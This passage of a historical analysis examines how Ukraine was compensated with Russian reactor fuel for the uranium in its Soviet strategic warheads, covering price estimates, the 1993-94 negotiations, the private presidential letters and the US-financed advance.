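The enrichment price was between the American production cost and the market price. According to Bukharin, the US Enrichment Corporation (USEC), the new government company that would buy the Russian uranium, could produce a separative work unit (SWU) in its own plants for $60 to $75. Its customers paid $90 to $118 under existing contracts, and the market price was around $100. USEC's transition manager, Nick Timbers, said the company would not pay a "political premium" for Russian uranium. Bukharin thought the true cost of American enrichment might well be higher than the official figures,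 in which case the price included no premium.

The natural uranium was harder to sell. The spot price was $31.75 a kilogram for buyers covered by American trade restrictions and $24.75 for others. In 1991, the United States had begun investigating the dumping of cheap Soviet uranium, and an October 1992 agreement tied Russian export quotas to the price of uranium, which had not reached the level needed to open the first quota. Competition made sales in Europe and East Asia nearly impossible. Bukharin concluded that the surplus natural uranium displaced by the Russian LEU would have "no practical market value".

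USEC had protected itself against this by agreeing to pay Russia for the natural uranium only after reselling or using it. On the first 10 tons of HEU, worth $238 million at the full price, Russia could count on only $151 million, for the enrichment. The other $87 million, for the natural uranium, might come much later.

This part of the price kept causing trouble. Thomas Neff, who had proposed the purchase in a newspaper article in October 1991, recalled in an account published by the nuclear fuel consultancy UxC that the economics were "anything but simple", above all for the natural uranium. He had expected the US Department of Energy to use it in its own plants and so cover the cost of the deal, but the creation of USEC upset that plan. Another UxC commentary, written about five years into the deal, says the natural uranium was unexpectedly "dropped back in" Russia's lap and warns of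 a dispute over the price of enrichment. The Arms Control Association's *Decision Time for the HEU Deal* later objected that USEC would charge American utilities high prices while paying Russia far less than the market price.

The deal survived these disputes. *Energy from Bombs* (Timbie, 2004) recounts a wide variety of obstacles and the practical solutions to them, and an oral history from the Columbia Climate School (2026) describes the removal of all 500 tons over two decades. But the disputes mean that $780 is not a reliable exact measure of fair value. Two governments negotiated the price, and the product had few permitted buyers.

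### What the strategic warheads were worth

At $780 a kilogram, the first 100 tons of LEU would have been worth $78 million, not including the cost of turning it into fuel assemblies. Assuming Ukraine received 100 tons for every 200 warheads, it received half a ton, worth $390,000, per warhead. At that rate, it would have received 950 tons, worth about $740 million, for its 1,900 strategic warheads.

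The choice of blendstock does not affect this estimate, because the calculation starts from the amount of LEU. The result depends mainly on the assumption of half a ton of LEU per warhead, and less on the number of warheads. Handler's lowest count of 1,514 warheads gives $590 million, and the Pentagon's count of 1,984 gives about $774 million.

Another estimate starts from the amount of HEU in each warhead. At $23,800 a kilogram, the HEU in 1,900 warheads would be worth about $680 million if the warheads averaged 15 kilograms each, and $1.13 billion if they averaged 25. Each additional kilogram in the average adds about $45 million.

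The estimated value varies by a similar amount with market prices. The 950 tons would be worth about $580 million at the lowest prices Bukharin reports ($24.75 for natural uranium and $60 for a SWU) and about $980 million at the highest ($31.75 and $118). If the fuel were enriched to 3.6 per cent instead of 4.4, it would be worth about $600 a kilogram at the contract's prices, which would reduce the total from $740 million to about $570 million.

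When the presidents signed, the Los Angeles Times' *Ukraine Disarmament Deal Met With a Note of Disdain* reported that the deal was worth about $1 billion "by some estimates", without saying whose, and that the Ukrainian parliament put fair compensation at $3 billion. It gave no calculation for either figure, but one can work out how much HEU each would require at the American price.

| Value | Where it comes from | HEU it would require |
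|---|---|---|
| About $740 million | Half a ton of LEU per warhead at $780 a kilogram | 16 kg in each of 1,900 strategic warheads |
| About $1 billion | Unnamed estimates in the Los Angeles Times | 22 kg in each strategic warhead |
| $3 billion | The Rada, in the same report | 66 kg in each strategic warhead, or 29 kg if the sum also covers 2,500 tactical warheads |

The figure of $1 billion is plausible. Uranium worth that much would amount to about 42 tons of HEU, or an average of 22 kilograms per warhead, which is only slightly above the range of the blending examples. The figure might also include the value of manufacturing or some of the American aid.

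The Rada's $3 billion figure is very hard to defend as a price for the strategic uranium alone, because it would take 126 tons of HEU, a quarter of what Russia planned to sell to the United States over twenty years, from a small fraction of the Soviet arsenal. The deputies may also have been counting the tactical warheads, for which the Rada had demanded payment in November 1993. If so, the required average falls to 29 kilograms of HEU per warhead with the official American count of 2,500 tactical warheads, and to about 21 kilograms with the highest outside estimate of 4,200. That would make $3 billion an optimistic but not absurd estimate of the uranium's value before costs. The governments paid for the tactical warheads separately, with a debt write-off that Pifer puts at $400 million to $520 million.

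American officials only hinted at what they thought the uranium was worth. Pifer writes that in early 1993 they suggested Russia could pay for the strategic uranium by cancelling some or all of Ukraine's energy debt. The gas debt was $1.5 billion to $2 billion, so they presumably thought the uranium was worth a substantial part of that. This is weak evidence, since "some" could mean any amount.

Russian negotiators offered a formula rather than a sum. Dubinin had decided to leave himself no room to bargain, because he thought haggling over nuclear weapons was improper and likely to cause delay. He describes his opening offer as the most Russia could do. If that was true, Ukraine had nothing to gain by holding out for a better formula. But the Ukrainians had no independent way to know whether the offer was final, and negotiators do not usually believe an opponent who claims to have opened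 with his best offer.

Kostenko disagreed about what to count. He claimed at Irpin that Ukraine owned the warheads themselves. If so, it might have processed the material at home and kept its full value, including whatever Russia would otherwise have deducted for its work. This claim is larger than the one in the formula, but Dubinin gives no figure for it.

### The missing plutonium

The formula covered only uranium, so critics could say that Russia got the plutonium for free. Nikopelov expected about 100 tons of plutonium alongside the 400 to 500 tons of HEU. If Ukraine's warheads contained the two materials in the same ratio, and plutonium were priced the same as HEU per kilogram, paying for it would add 20 to 25 per cent to the compensation, or about $150 million to $185 million on an estimate of $740 million.

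Pifer argues that plutonium had no legal commercial value. HEU can be diluted with natural uranium to make ordinary reactor fuel, but weapons plutonium has no natural counterpart to dilute it with. A fuel plant has to mix it with uranium oxide in special facilities that protect workers, because plutonium is highly toxic. A few reactors in western Europe did use this kind of fuel, made with plutonium from spent fuel, so "no value" is a little too strong if it means that nobody could get energy from plutonium. But no one had offered to buy Russia's weapons plutonium, and making it into fuel might have cost more than the fuel was worth.

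The plutonium also had to be guarded. Bukharin reports that the Russian ministry cut a planned storage site for weapons material from 110,000 containers to 40,000 because it expected to sell the HEU. It expected no such sale of plutonium, so an honest account of the plutonium might have produced a charge to Ukraine rather than a payment.

The Russian wording gave Ukraine some reason to raise the subject of plutonium, because Dubinin's plan referred to "fissile materials", a term that covers it. The Trilateral Statement referred only to the value of highly enriched uranium. The warheads also contained tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that boosts the explosion. Pifer mentions tritium only as an expense, because it decays and a state that keeps warheads has to replace it.

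Outsiders can check part of this dispute. The plutonium certainly existed, it was clear at the time that there was no market for it, and Russian officials disclosed a national total. But the amount in Ukraine's warheads was secret, for the same reasons as the amount of HEU.

### Russia's advantage in information

The secrecy about HEU is the most serious objection to the formula, because the compensation depended on how much HEU the average warhead contained. Russia owed the compensation and also held that figure. Each kilogram of HEU that Russia left out of its figure for the average warhead would have saved it about $45 million worth of fuel.

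Dubinin recalls that at Irpin the Ukrainian delegation's nuclear energy specialists complained that Kyiv lacked the data to compare the possible forms of payment, and admitted they were afraid of miscalculating. Vitaly Konovalov, the Russian first deputy minister for atomic energy, tried to answer their questions, but they kept asking for more information. When Ukrainian experts came to Moscow on 16 February 1993, the Russians gave them what Dubinin calls all the documents on the warheads and on processing their nuclear components. The Russians suggested starting to draft an agreement immediately, but the Ukrainians refused and took the papers home to study.

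Dubinin presents this as patience on Russia's part, and his account does suggest that Russia gave Ukraine a fair amount of documentation. But he was the chief negotiator for Russia, which held the data, and his memoir does not say whether the documents included the weight of HEU in each type of warhead. That weight would have been among the most sensitive facts about Soviet bombs. Russia also had a legitimate reason to withhold it, since it had promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to help other states acquire nuclear weapons.

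Guarding the warheads did little to help Ukraine measure the uranium inside. Its troops could count the warheads but not open them, and Bukharin notes that instruments have difficulty detecting HEU behind shielding.

The right to watch the dismantling did not solve the problem either. Pifer says its purpose was to confirm that Russia had disassembled the weapons and would not reuse them, and he mentions no right to weigh the uranium. Even this was a considerable concession, which the Russian military regarded as nearly unprecedented. Russian experts did not want to discuss the details in front of Americans.

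The United States took more precautions over its own purchase. It wanted assurance that the LEU came from weapons and not from Russia's idle enrichment plants. In September 1993, the two governments signed a memorandum on measures to show this, with more than a dozen annexes. The drafts provided for American inspectors at the blending plant and techniques for measuring the age of the HEU. Russia would also send inspectors to the American plant that received the uranium. These measures could show where the uranium came from. The United States did not need to know how much came from each warhead, because it paid by the kilogram for the LEU it received. Ukraine was paid according to the warheads it had sent away, so it needed to know the amount in each one, which was the figure Russia was least willing to disclose.

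One defence of the formula is that Russia had limited room to cheat. American officials knew a good deal about nuclear weapons in general, and they had told Russia that the HEU Purchase Agreement depended on fair payment to Ukraine. By December 1993, according to Bukharin, uncertainty over how Russia would share the revenue with Ukraine and Kazakhstan was the main obstacle to the American purchase. Russia might have lost a $12 billion sale if it had given an implausibly low figure. These checks would have discouraged a gross understatement, but they would not have revealed an error of a few kilograms per warhead, which was enough to change the total by $100 million or more.

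### Russia's bill

Russia also supplied the figure for its own costs. It was the only available contractor, since Ukraine had no plant to dismantle warheads or blend HEU. Dubinin thought Kyiv's idea of building one was too unrealistic to discuss. He writes that no serious specialist would risk taking apart a warhead that another country had designed. If he was right, Ukraine could not hire anyone else and had to rely on Russia's honesty or on outside pressure.

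Ukraine's compensation could depend substantially on how much Russia charged for the blendstock. In LEU made with 1.5 per cent blendstock, about a third of the U-235 comes from the blendstock, which belonged to Russia. At the contract's prices for natural uranium and enrichment, the 29.5 kilograms of blendstock needed for each kilogram of HEU would be worth about $4,700, a fifth of the value of the resulting LEU. If Russia charged the full amount, the $740 million estimate would fall to about $600 million before any charge for dismantling, conversion or manufacture. But according to Bukharin, Russia could make the blendstock by re-enriching waste from earlier production, so its actual cost might have been much lower. The formula, as Pifer and Dubinin describe it, does not specify whether Ukraine would pay the value at contract prices or Russia's actual cost.

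A deduction was fair in principle, because converting bomb metal into reactor fuel is skilled industrial work that Ukraine would have had to pay somebody to do even if everyone had accepted its ownership of the warheads. Ukraine could compare Russia's charges for conversion and fuel manufacture with other suppliers' prices, since both are ordinary commercial services, but it had no such comparison for dismantling because nobody sold that service.

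### A poor market for uranium

Ukraine was also giving up its uranium at a bad time to sell. There were few buyers, the United States restricted imports, and the Soviet collapse had put a lot of material on the market. A critic could fairly argue that a seller who could wait would get a better price.

The objection to the low price is weaker because Ukraine was paid in fuel. A reactor gets the same energy from a fuel assembly whatever the price of uranium, and Ukraine was not planning to trade its LEU. The low price affected Ukraine mainly through the deduction, because Russia needed to keep more of the uranium to cover a given bill.

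Ukraine got better terms than Russia in two respects. A fuel assembly contains both the natural uranium and the enrichment, so Ukraine would receive both parts of the value on delivery, while Russia had to wait for USEC to pay for the natural uranium. Ukraine was also due all its fuel over the same period as it gave up the warheads, a process Kravchuk had privately promised to complete by June 1996. Most of the HEU in the American deal would not earn Russia anything until after 1998. For a country short of energy and cash, these advantages could easily be worth more than the chance of a higher price ten years later.

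Complaints about the market are fairly easy to check because the American contract price, the spot prices and the trade restrictions were all public. This evidence supports the view that uranium was cheap in 1993 and 1994, but not a value of $3 billion for the strategic warheads, since even Bukharin's highest prices raise the $740 million estimate by only about a third.

### Commercial value and military value

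Much of the resentment in Kyiv arose because Ukraine was compensated only for the value of the warheads' contents as fuel. As part of the Soviet Union, Ukraine had contributed to the vast expense of building them as weapons, but the formula was never meant to account for that.

It is hard to say what the higher price should have been. Kuchma said a full cycle of warhead production would cost at least $160 billion. Viktor Mikhailov, the Russian minister for atomic energy, wrote in 1994 that Russia's entire nuclear complex was valued at about $5 billion. Both men were arguing that Ukraine could not afford to be a nuclear power, not proposing a price for its warheads, and their figures are too far apart to be much use in setting one. The cost of building an arsenal is also a poor guide to the value of an old one. According to officers of Ukraine's rocket forces cited by Pifer, the warheads had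 a service life of no more than 10 to 15 years, and many would reach the end of it by the late 1990s.

There was also no legitimate buyer for a working warhead. Russia could not pay Ukraine for the warheads' military value without treating them as Ukrainian weapons, which it refused to do. Such a price would also have encouraged other governments to see a nuclear arsenal as something to acquire and sell. The commercial formula avoided these problems by pricing the uranium as if it had never been in a bomb.

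The formula therefore set a reasonable price for reactor material, provided that Russia gave honest figures for the HEU and its costs. It included no compensation for the loss of whatever military protection the weapons offered. For that, Ukraine had to rely on the security assurances, which nobody tried to value in tons of fuel.

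## How was the compensation negotiated?

Russia offered Ukraine reactor fuel for its warhead uranium in the first round of talks, in January 1993, and the settlement a year later kept the offer almost unchanged. In between, the governments argued mainly about whether Ukraine would give up all its strategic warheads in return, and by when. Ukraine also demanded payment for the tactical warheads that were already in Russia.

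### The opening offer

Yeltsin and Kravchuk ordered the talks when they met in Moscow on 15 January 1993. According to Dubinin, they told their governments to settle everything connected with START I, including how to turn the nuclear material in the warheads into fuel for Ukrainian power stations. Reactor fuel was therefore on the agenda before the delegations met at Irpin eleven days later, and Ukraine did not have to argue for compensation in principle.

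Dubinin wanted a quick agreement, so he opened with what he regarded as Russia's maximum offer, a "peace dividend" of reactor fuel in exchange for all the strategic warheads. This left him with nothing more to offer in return for a Ukrainian concession. Kostenko was in less of a hurry, and had said before the meeting that talks on nuclear weapons could last twenty or thirty years.

The delegations split into three working groups. Military officers were to agree on a schedule for removing the warheads, while Konovalov and the nuclear energy specialists worked out the size of the peace dividend. Missile engineers dealt with maintenance, because each country had missiles that the other had built. The size of the dividend depended on the removal schedule, since Russia would pay only for warheads it received.

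The officers made no progress. Dubinin asked Ivan Bizhan, a Ukrainian deputy defence minister, whether Ukraine meant to eliminate all its nuclear weapons or only some of them, and requested a written answer by morning. In the morning Kostenko said his side needed several more days. The energy specialists could not finish either, because the Ukrainians wanted more data before discussing the Russian draft. The delegations then agreed that Russia would provide written material on processing the contents of the warheads, and Ukraine would state in writing what it intended to do with the weapons.

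Russia handed over its documents on 16 February. Eight days later, Ukrainian officers came to Moscow without the promised statement and refused to discuss the subject. When Dubinin telephoned Kostenko, Kostenko said that the Foreign Ministry did not want it discussed and that he couldn't help. This is Dubinin's version, and Kostenko wrote his own, which the National Security Archive (2019) describes as "an alternative view". Dubinin took the refusal as a sign of Ukraine's growing nuclear ambitions. It could equally have been caution, because Ukraine did not yet know what it would be paid and so had good reason not to promise delivery.

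The second round, near Moscow on 2 and 3 March, brought a little progress. The two sides wrote down some points about the fuel and agreed to cover the outstanding issues in three agreements: one on disposing of the warheads, one on keeping them safe in the meantime and one on servicing the missiles. The Ukrainians invited the Russians to Kyiv for the next round but never named a date. Russian Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin then took Dubinin along to present the drafts when he met Kuchma that spring and summer in Kyiv, Kharkiv and Rostov-on-Don. The Ukrainians listened but avoided making any decision.

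### Debt relief or fuel?

US officials were meanwhile discussing compensation with Russia and Ukraine separately. Early in 1993 they had proposed paying Ukraine through debt relief, which would have been much simpler than supplying fuel because it needed no factory or delivery schedule. Pifer recalls that the Russians disliked this idea and preferred to pay in fuel, though they showed little enthusiasm for that either. He does not explain why they preferred fuel. One likely reason is that the debt gave Russia some hold over Ukraine, even if it was never repaid, while Russia could make the fuel in plants that were short of work.

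The Americans accepted that Ukraine could be paid in fuel and pressed Russia to include this in any deal for the warheads. Their leverage was the HEU Purchase Agreement, which they had made conditional on fair payment to Ukraine.

Russian officials were still uneasy in July, when Georgiy Mamedov, a deputy foreign minister, led a delegation to Washington for talks with Strobe Talbott, the State Department's ambassador-at-large for the former Soviet states. According to a U.S. Department of Defense memo on the visit, *Talbott/Mamedov Talks* (1993), the Americans explained a plan to take the warheads off Ukraine's missiles early. The Russians gave the plan general but unofficial approval. They worried, however, that paying Ukraine for the uranium would implicitly settle the ownership dispute in Ukraine's favour, and that Ukraine would start with its older SS-19s and never get to the SS-24s.

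That summer the Americans drafted a joint statement for the three governments that included a way to compensate Ukraine. According to *Ukraine Chronology*, an American timeline of the talks, they gave the draft only to Russia. This order made sense because Russia would be paying, but it meant that Ukraine was not yet taking full part in discussions of its own compensation.

### Agreement in Kyiv and a new demand in London

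Kuchma and Chernomyrdin restarted the direct talks in early August, and Dubinin flew to Kyiv on the 13th. Russia now sent Mikhailov, the minister in charge of the plants that would make the fuel, and Ukraine replaced Kostenko with Shmarov, whom Dubinin describes as constructive and decisive. Within two days the delegations had drafted an agreement to exchange all the warheads for fuel, leaving only the time limit to the two presidents. The offer was essentially the one Kostenko's delegation had declined to discuss in detail seven months earlier, so the breakthrough came from a change in Ukraine's position, or at least in its negotiators.

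Dubinin went straight on to London for the first meeting of all three governments, which Yeltsin had proposed to Clinton at a summit in Tokyo in July. He and Pifer describe the meeting differently. Dubinin writes that he showed the Kyiv drafts to the American experts, who found nothing to add and remarked with a smile that there was nothing left to discuss. He says no real three-way discussion followed. Pifer writes that the three delegations reviewed the issues, and that the Ukrainians insisted Russia also pay for the uranium in the tactical warheads it had taken away in 1992.

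The Russians refused to supply fuel in return for the tactical warheads. Talbott later suggested to Mamedov that Russia instead write off part of Ukraine's energy debt, a form of payment Russia had rejected for the strategic warheads. He pointed out that Ukraine's economy was in such a poor state that Russia had little prospect of collecting the money anyway.

Pifer's account is more convincing on this point. He draws on a 2008 workshop where American, Russian and Ukrainian participants compared their recollections, and the claim over tactical warheads certainly came up again in November and January. Dubinin could be right that the Kyiv drafts were complete, since they dealt with the strategic warheads, but he could still have underrated what was missing. He also had a stake in the matter. According to Pifer, Dubinin thought the Americans in London were trying to undercut his talks with Ukraine.

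### The Massandra summit

Yeltsin and Kravchuk met at Massandra in early September. They confirmed the Kyiv drafts and added the missing time limit, under which all nuclear weapons would leave Ukraine within two years of the Rada's ratification of START I and the Lisbon Protocol. They also announced the exchange of Black Sea Fleet ships for debt relief. The exchange involved $2.5 billion, more than Pifer's estimate of the whole gas debt. If it had gone through, Russia might have had little debt left to write off for the tactical warheads.

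Both deals collapsed almost at once. Critics in the Rada and elsewhere in Kyiv accused Kravchuk of giving up too much for too little. Russia accused Ukraine of altering the nuclear agreement so that Ukraine was no longer committed to transferring "all" the weapons. Pifer writes that Anton Buteyko, Kravchuk's foreign policy adviser, reportedly struck out the word. Russian and Ukrainian officials disagree about when he did so. Removing it before the two sides finalised and initialled the document would have been ordinary bargaining, but removing it afterwards would have changed a text that both had already accepted.

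The word "all" mattered because of the SS-24s. In late July, Kravchuk had claimed that START I did not cover these 46 missiles and that Ukraine would keep them. They carried 460 warheads, nearly a quarter of the strategic total. Without "all" in the text, Ukraine could have kept these warheads and still received fuel for the others. It would have lost only the fuel due for the 460, worth about $180 million at the American price and half a ton of LEU per warhead, so payment by the warhead gave it little incentive to hand over the last ones. Removing those was worth much more than that to Russia and the United States, because even a few hundred warheads would have left Ukraine with one of the world's larger nuclear arsenals.

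Dubinin and other Russian officials believed that Russia and Ukraine would have reached agreement on their own. Ukrainian officials saw little future in talks with Russia alone and turned to the United States. The former negotiators were still arguing about whether American involvement had been necessary at the 2008 workshop. The Americans had been content to leave the matter to Moscow and Kyiv, but after Massandra they decided to take part directly. Mamedov warned Talbott that officials in Kyiv would resent losing "the strongest card in their hand" and that many Russians would see the Americans as meddling in a family quarrel.

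### The Rada's conditions

In mid-November 1993, Kravchuk asked the Rada to approve START I and its associated documents. By Dubinin's account, fewer than 170 deputies voted in favour, when 221 votes were needed. On 18 November the deputies instead passed their own resolution of ratification, with conditions that rejected several of the commitments in those documents. Neither Russia nor the United States would accept the resolution.

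The deputies renounced the promise to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the shortest possible time and again claimed ownership of the weapons. They held that Ukraine had to eliminate only 36 per cent of its strategic launchers and 42 per cent of the warheads, and they made even this conditional on security guarantees and financial assistance. Pifer thinks the percentages came from a Ukrainian calculation of the country's share of the reductions required by START I. The deputies also demanded compensation for the uranium in the tactical warheads.

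Forty-two per cent of the 1,900 strategic warheads is about 800, so Ukraine would have kept some 1,100. The Rada was asking Russia to pay for an additional group of warheads while offering fewer than half of the strategic ones, and no Russian government was likely to agree to that. But the resolution showed which demands would have to be met before the Rada would cooperate, as a former Ukrainian diplomat later told Pifer, and some of them could readily be met. The Americans were already prepared to pay for dismantling, and Talbott had suggested a way to pay for the tactical warheads. The US embassy in Kyiv thought the vote might even help the talks.

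Kravchuk publicly called the outcome a major political mistake and promised to bring the treaties before the next parliament. Ten days after the Moscow signing, however, his *Letter of President L. Kravchuk to Speaker of the Verkhovna Rada* (1994) presented the talks with Russia and the United States as measures to carry out the Rada's resolution.

### The Kyiv and Washington talks

Clinton was due to visit Yeltsin in Moscow in mid-January 1994, and US officials decided to use the visit as a deadline. Vice President Al Gore was in Moscow on 15 and 16 December 1993 to meet Chernomyrdin, who complained that Kyiv was telling the Russians one thing and the Americans another. Talbott proposed that he and Mamedov go to Kyiv and listen to the Ukrainians together. They left on the military aircraft of William Perry, the US deputy secretary of defence. Mamedov was the only member of the Russian delegation.

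Shmarov again led for Ukraine. The three sides discussed compensation, security assurances and American help with dismantling, and Pifer writes that the talks went well. Compensation was easier to settle with all three sides present, since Ukraine was to receive fuel that Russia would make, and Russia needed American money to start making it. Talbott invited the Russians and Ukrainians to Washington to finish the work.

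They met there on 3 and 4 January and worked from American drafts of the Trilateral Statement and the annex. Payment in fuel for the strategic warheads was no longer in dispute. The Americans arranged the $60 million advance because the Russian atomic energy ministry could not easily afford to begin without it. Two points remained open at the end of the second day. The annex did not specify when the last warhead would leave Ukraine, and the Ukrainians still wanted payment for the tactical warheads.

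Shmarov was willing to promise that all the warheads would be gone by 1 June 1996, but he didn't want the date published. Kyiv's public position was that Ukraine had the seven years allowed by START I. The treaty had not yet taken effect, so the seven years could not end before 2001. If the date were published, the deputies, who had voted seven weeks earlier to keep most of the warheads, would learn that Kravchuk was giving up all of them at least four and a half years sooner than the treaty required. Parliamentary elections were also due in March.

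Mamedov had a similar problem with the tactical warheads. Russia was now ready to write off some of Ukraine's energy debt for them, but he said it could not admit this in public. The Soviet Union had stationed tactical warheads in many of its republics, and Russia had since removed them all. If the other republics learned that Russia had compensated Ukraine, they might ask for money too. The three sides were close to agreement on both points and differed mainly over what they could publish. Mamedov left for New York before they found a solution.

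### The private letters

The Americans then realised that the three presidents could make both promises in an exchange of private letters rather than in the Statement or the annex. US officials drafted the texts and took them to a hurried meeting at the Ukrainian embassy, where Shmarov and Deputy Foreign Minister Borys Tarasyuk accepted them. Talbott telephoned Mamedov in New York and got his tentative agreement.

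Kravchuk's letter promised to remove every nuclear warhead by 1 June 1996. That date matches the period of 28½ months that Yeltsin gave on the day of the signing, so Pifer's figure of 24½ months after the Moscow meeting must be a slip. Yeltsin's letter promised compensation for the uranium in the tactical warheads and set a four-month limit for agreeing on the amount. Clinton's letter noted that he had received letters from the other two containing these points. He made no new promises, but he became a witness to both commitments, so Russia and Ukraine each had someone to complain to if the other broke its unpublished promise.

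The annex tied the remaining fuel to the same undefined period as the remaining warheads, so the date in Kravchuk's private letter was a deadline for Russia's fuel deliveries as well as Ukraine's warhead transfers.

Kravchuk's was the firmer of the two main promises, because he committed to a date while Yeltsin committed only to negotiating a sum. Secrecy hid a concession that the Rada would have attacked, but it also kept Kravchuk from defending the agreement in public by pointing out that he had won the payment for tactical warheads that the Rada had demanded in November.

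The American approach already included confidential promises. Ukraine's ambassador in Washington, O. Bilorus, wrote in a report to Kyiv on an earlier conversation with Talbott that confidential information on how many SS-24s would be deactivated early, and when, would be enough to clear the way for a meeting of the presidents. The January letters put such promises in writing at the highest level. The US secretary of state, Warren Christopher, assured Kravchuk that his government would try to keep even the letters' existence secret. They eventually became known, and some people called them secret protocols.

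### Last doubts and the signing

Clinton approved all the texts on 5 January, and the US embassies delivered them in Moscow and Kyiv the next day. On 10 January, officials met in Moscow to check that the English, Russian and Ukrainian versions matched. The Ukrainian delegation, led by Kostyantyn Hryshchenko of the Foreign Ministry, seemed to have instructions to change parts of the Statement, and the Americans replied that they had no authority to reopen it. By then the agreement was public. Sullivan (1994), in *Clinton-Kravchuk Agenda to Focus on Nuclear Arms Agreement*, reported on 11 January that Clinton had telephoned Kravchuk from his plane and would discuss the deal with him in Kyiv the following day.

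According to Pifer, Kravchuk was having second thoughts when Clinton arrived. Clinton told him privately that backing out would put his welcome in Moscow at risk, set back or destroy the three-way talks, and seriously damage relations with the United States. Kravchuk then agreed to sign.

The official American record of their meeting at Boryspil airport, the White House's *Three-Plus-Three Meeting with President Kravchuk of Ukraine* (1994), gives a calmer account. Kravchuk defends the agreement and asks the United States to act as its guarantor. Clinton brings up the tactical warheads himself, noting that the amount of compensation is due to be settled by 14 May and offering to ask Yeltsin to start talks in February. Christopher then warns, "in an excess of caution", that the Moscow ceremony will not be a negotiating session. He says the United States would move promptly on compensation,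 but that it would be "disconcerting" to start negotiating on the day of the signing.

Christopher probably said this because he thought Kravchuk might try to bargain in Moscow. The record therefore gives Pifer some support, and Clinton may have delivered the blunter message outside the formal meeting. It also suggests that compensation was at least part of what troubled Kravchuk. That would be understandable, since he was about to commit to a date in return for a payment of unknown size.

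Yeltsin also had doubts, and at dinner in Moscow on 13 January he tried to reopen parts of the Statement. Clinton talked him out of it, saying he had needed to do the same in Kyiv the night before. Buteyko arrived late that evening with instructions for the Ukrainian delegation to finish, and the officials settled the remaining wording in the early hours of 14 January.

The three presidents met in the Kremlin at 8:35 that morning for twenty minutes. According to the White House's *Trilateral Meeting with President Boris Yeltsin of Russia on Security Issues* (1994), Yeltsin said the letters, the Statement and the annex formed a single package. He promised "just compensation" for the strategic weapons and negotiations over the uranium in the tactical ones, in line with his agreement with Kravchuk at Massandra. He added that the parties would take account of Russia's costs for storing and transporting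 the weapons, but did not say whether Russia would deduct them from the payment for the tactical warheads. When Clinton suggested that they go and sign, Yeltsin reminded him that they had to exchange the letters first. They exchanged and read them, Yeltsin said he was satisfied, and they left for the ceremony.

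## How was the exchange of warheads for fuel financed, timed and carried out?

Ukraine and Russia exchanged warheads for fuel in instalments, starting in March 1994. The United States advanced Russia the money to begin. Ukraine had sent its last warhead to Russia by 1 June 1996, but Russia was still delivering fuel, so Ukraine had to trust Russia to deliver the rest.

### The risk of going first

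Whichever country delivered first risked getting nothing in return. If Russia took the warheads and then withheld the fuel, Ukraine could not get the warheads back, because Russia would soon have dismantled many of them and the Non-Proliferation Treaty barred Russia from giving nuclear weapons to anyone. If Russia supplied all the fuel first, Ukraine could load it into its reactors and keep the warheads. Neither country could enforce the exchange in court, because the Trilateral Statement was not legally binding.

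When the Rada debated START I again on 3 February 1994, some deputies feared that Ukraine would lose its compensation if it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty immediately, according to *An Annotated Chronology of Post-Soviet Nuclear Disarmament 1991-1994*. The Rada ratified START I that day by 260 votes to 3, but a proposal to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty fell about 24 votes short.

Dividing the exchange into small parts limited what each country could lose. Ukraine sent its warheads by train, usually 60 at a time, so 1,900 warheads would take about 32 trains. If each warhead earned Ukraine half a ton of LEU, worth $390,000 at the American price, a trainload was worth about $23 million, or 3 per cent of the total. If Russia failed to pay for one trainload, Ukraine could hold back the next. Russia would have saved $23 million but risked not receiving the remaining warheads, so it had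 little reason to default. Ukraine likewise had little reason to stop the trains after receiving a fuel shipment, because it needed the next one.

This protection shrinks as the exchange goes on. After the last train left, Ukraine would have no warheads to withhold, so it would be safe only if Russia had already delivered all the fuel.

The annex to the Statement set only a first instalment for each side, due within ten months, and a single instalment that large left much room for dispute about who was behind. Russian and Ukrainian officials met in early February and agreed on precise monthly schedules for the warheads and the fuel. Pifer writes that this pleasantly surprised officials in Washington, who had expected to broker the details themselves. Russia had a reason to settle quickly without the Americans, because the talks also covered warhead dismantling, a sensitive subject. The Independent's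 *Draft deal on Ukraine nuclear arms* (1994) reported a preliminary agreement on 10 February. Kravchuk's adviser Anton Buteyko announced the same day that the two countries had worked out the details, less than four weeks after the Moscow signing.

### The American advance

The United States had promised the $60 million advance because Russia's atomic energy ministry was short of money. Only one Russian factory, in Novosibirsk, made fuel for Ukraine's water-cooled reactors. On 7 April 1994 its deputy director, Vladimir Rozhkov, warned that shipments to Ukraine might be disrupted because the Russian state, which had placed the order, was not meeting its commitments on time. Rozhkov had a reason to complain because he wanted his factory to be paid, but his warning fits what the diplomats said about the ministry's finances.

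The $60 million advance was about the right size for the first instalment. Nikolai Ermakov, head of the ministry's nuclear power department, said in April 1994 that dismantling a nuclear weapon cost $100,000. At that rate, the first 200 warheads would cost $20 million to dismantle, leaving $40 million for transport and fuel production. The LEU in the first 100 tons of fuel was worth $78 million at the American price, but Russia needed much less than that in cash because it already had uranium and idle enrichment plants. The advance could not have covered the whole exchange, because dismantling 1,900 warheads at Ermakov's rate would cost $190 million alone.

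The United States would deduct the $60 million from its later payments for Russian uranium, so Russia would in effect pay for Ukraine's fuel out of its future earnings. The United States would get uranium for its money, but it had to wait for it and took the risk that Russia might not deliver. At an interest rate of 8 per cent, the wait would cost about $5 million a year.

A Wilson Center summary of a talk by Pifer attributes the $60 million to the Nunn-Lugar programme. This is probably a mistake, because the annex and Pifer's own history both describe the $60 million as an advance against uranium purchases, whereas Nunn-Lugar money was aid.

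Timbie, a State Department adviser who had helped devise the security assurances, writes that the US government did not authorise USEC to sign the purchase contract until it had settled with Russia and Ukraine what would happen to the warheads. USEC and the Russian export company Techsnabexport signed the contract on 14 January 1994, the same day as the Trilateral Statement, so the advance could be deducted from payments under it.

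The date Russia received the money is less clear. On 22 March 1994, Mikhail Umanets, the chairman of Ukraine's atomic energy committee, said that Russia would supply the fuel once the United States paid the $60 million. More than two months after the signing, he evidently believed that the Americans had not yet paid. Two weeks later, Ukraine announced that the first fuel had arrived. The American money may have arrived in between, or Russia may have sent the fuel before being paid.

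### Did the United States get its money back?

The United States could not recover anything until Russia began delivering uranium. The US Energy Department's *HEU Agreement* page dates the first delivery to June 1995, more than a year after the first fuel reached Ukraine.

*Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2000), a report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, lists the deliveries and payments for each year. Russia had trouble with its blending equipment in 1995 and processed only 6.1 tons of HEU instead of the planned 10. USEC paid $92 million for the 186 tons of LEU delivered that year, which was still more than enough to recover the $60 million. It paid another $182 million for 1996.

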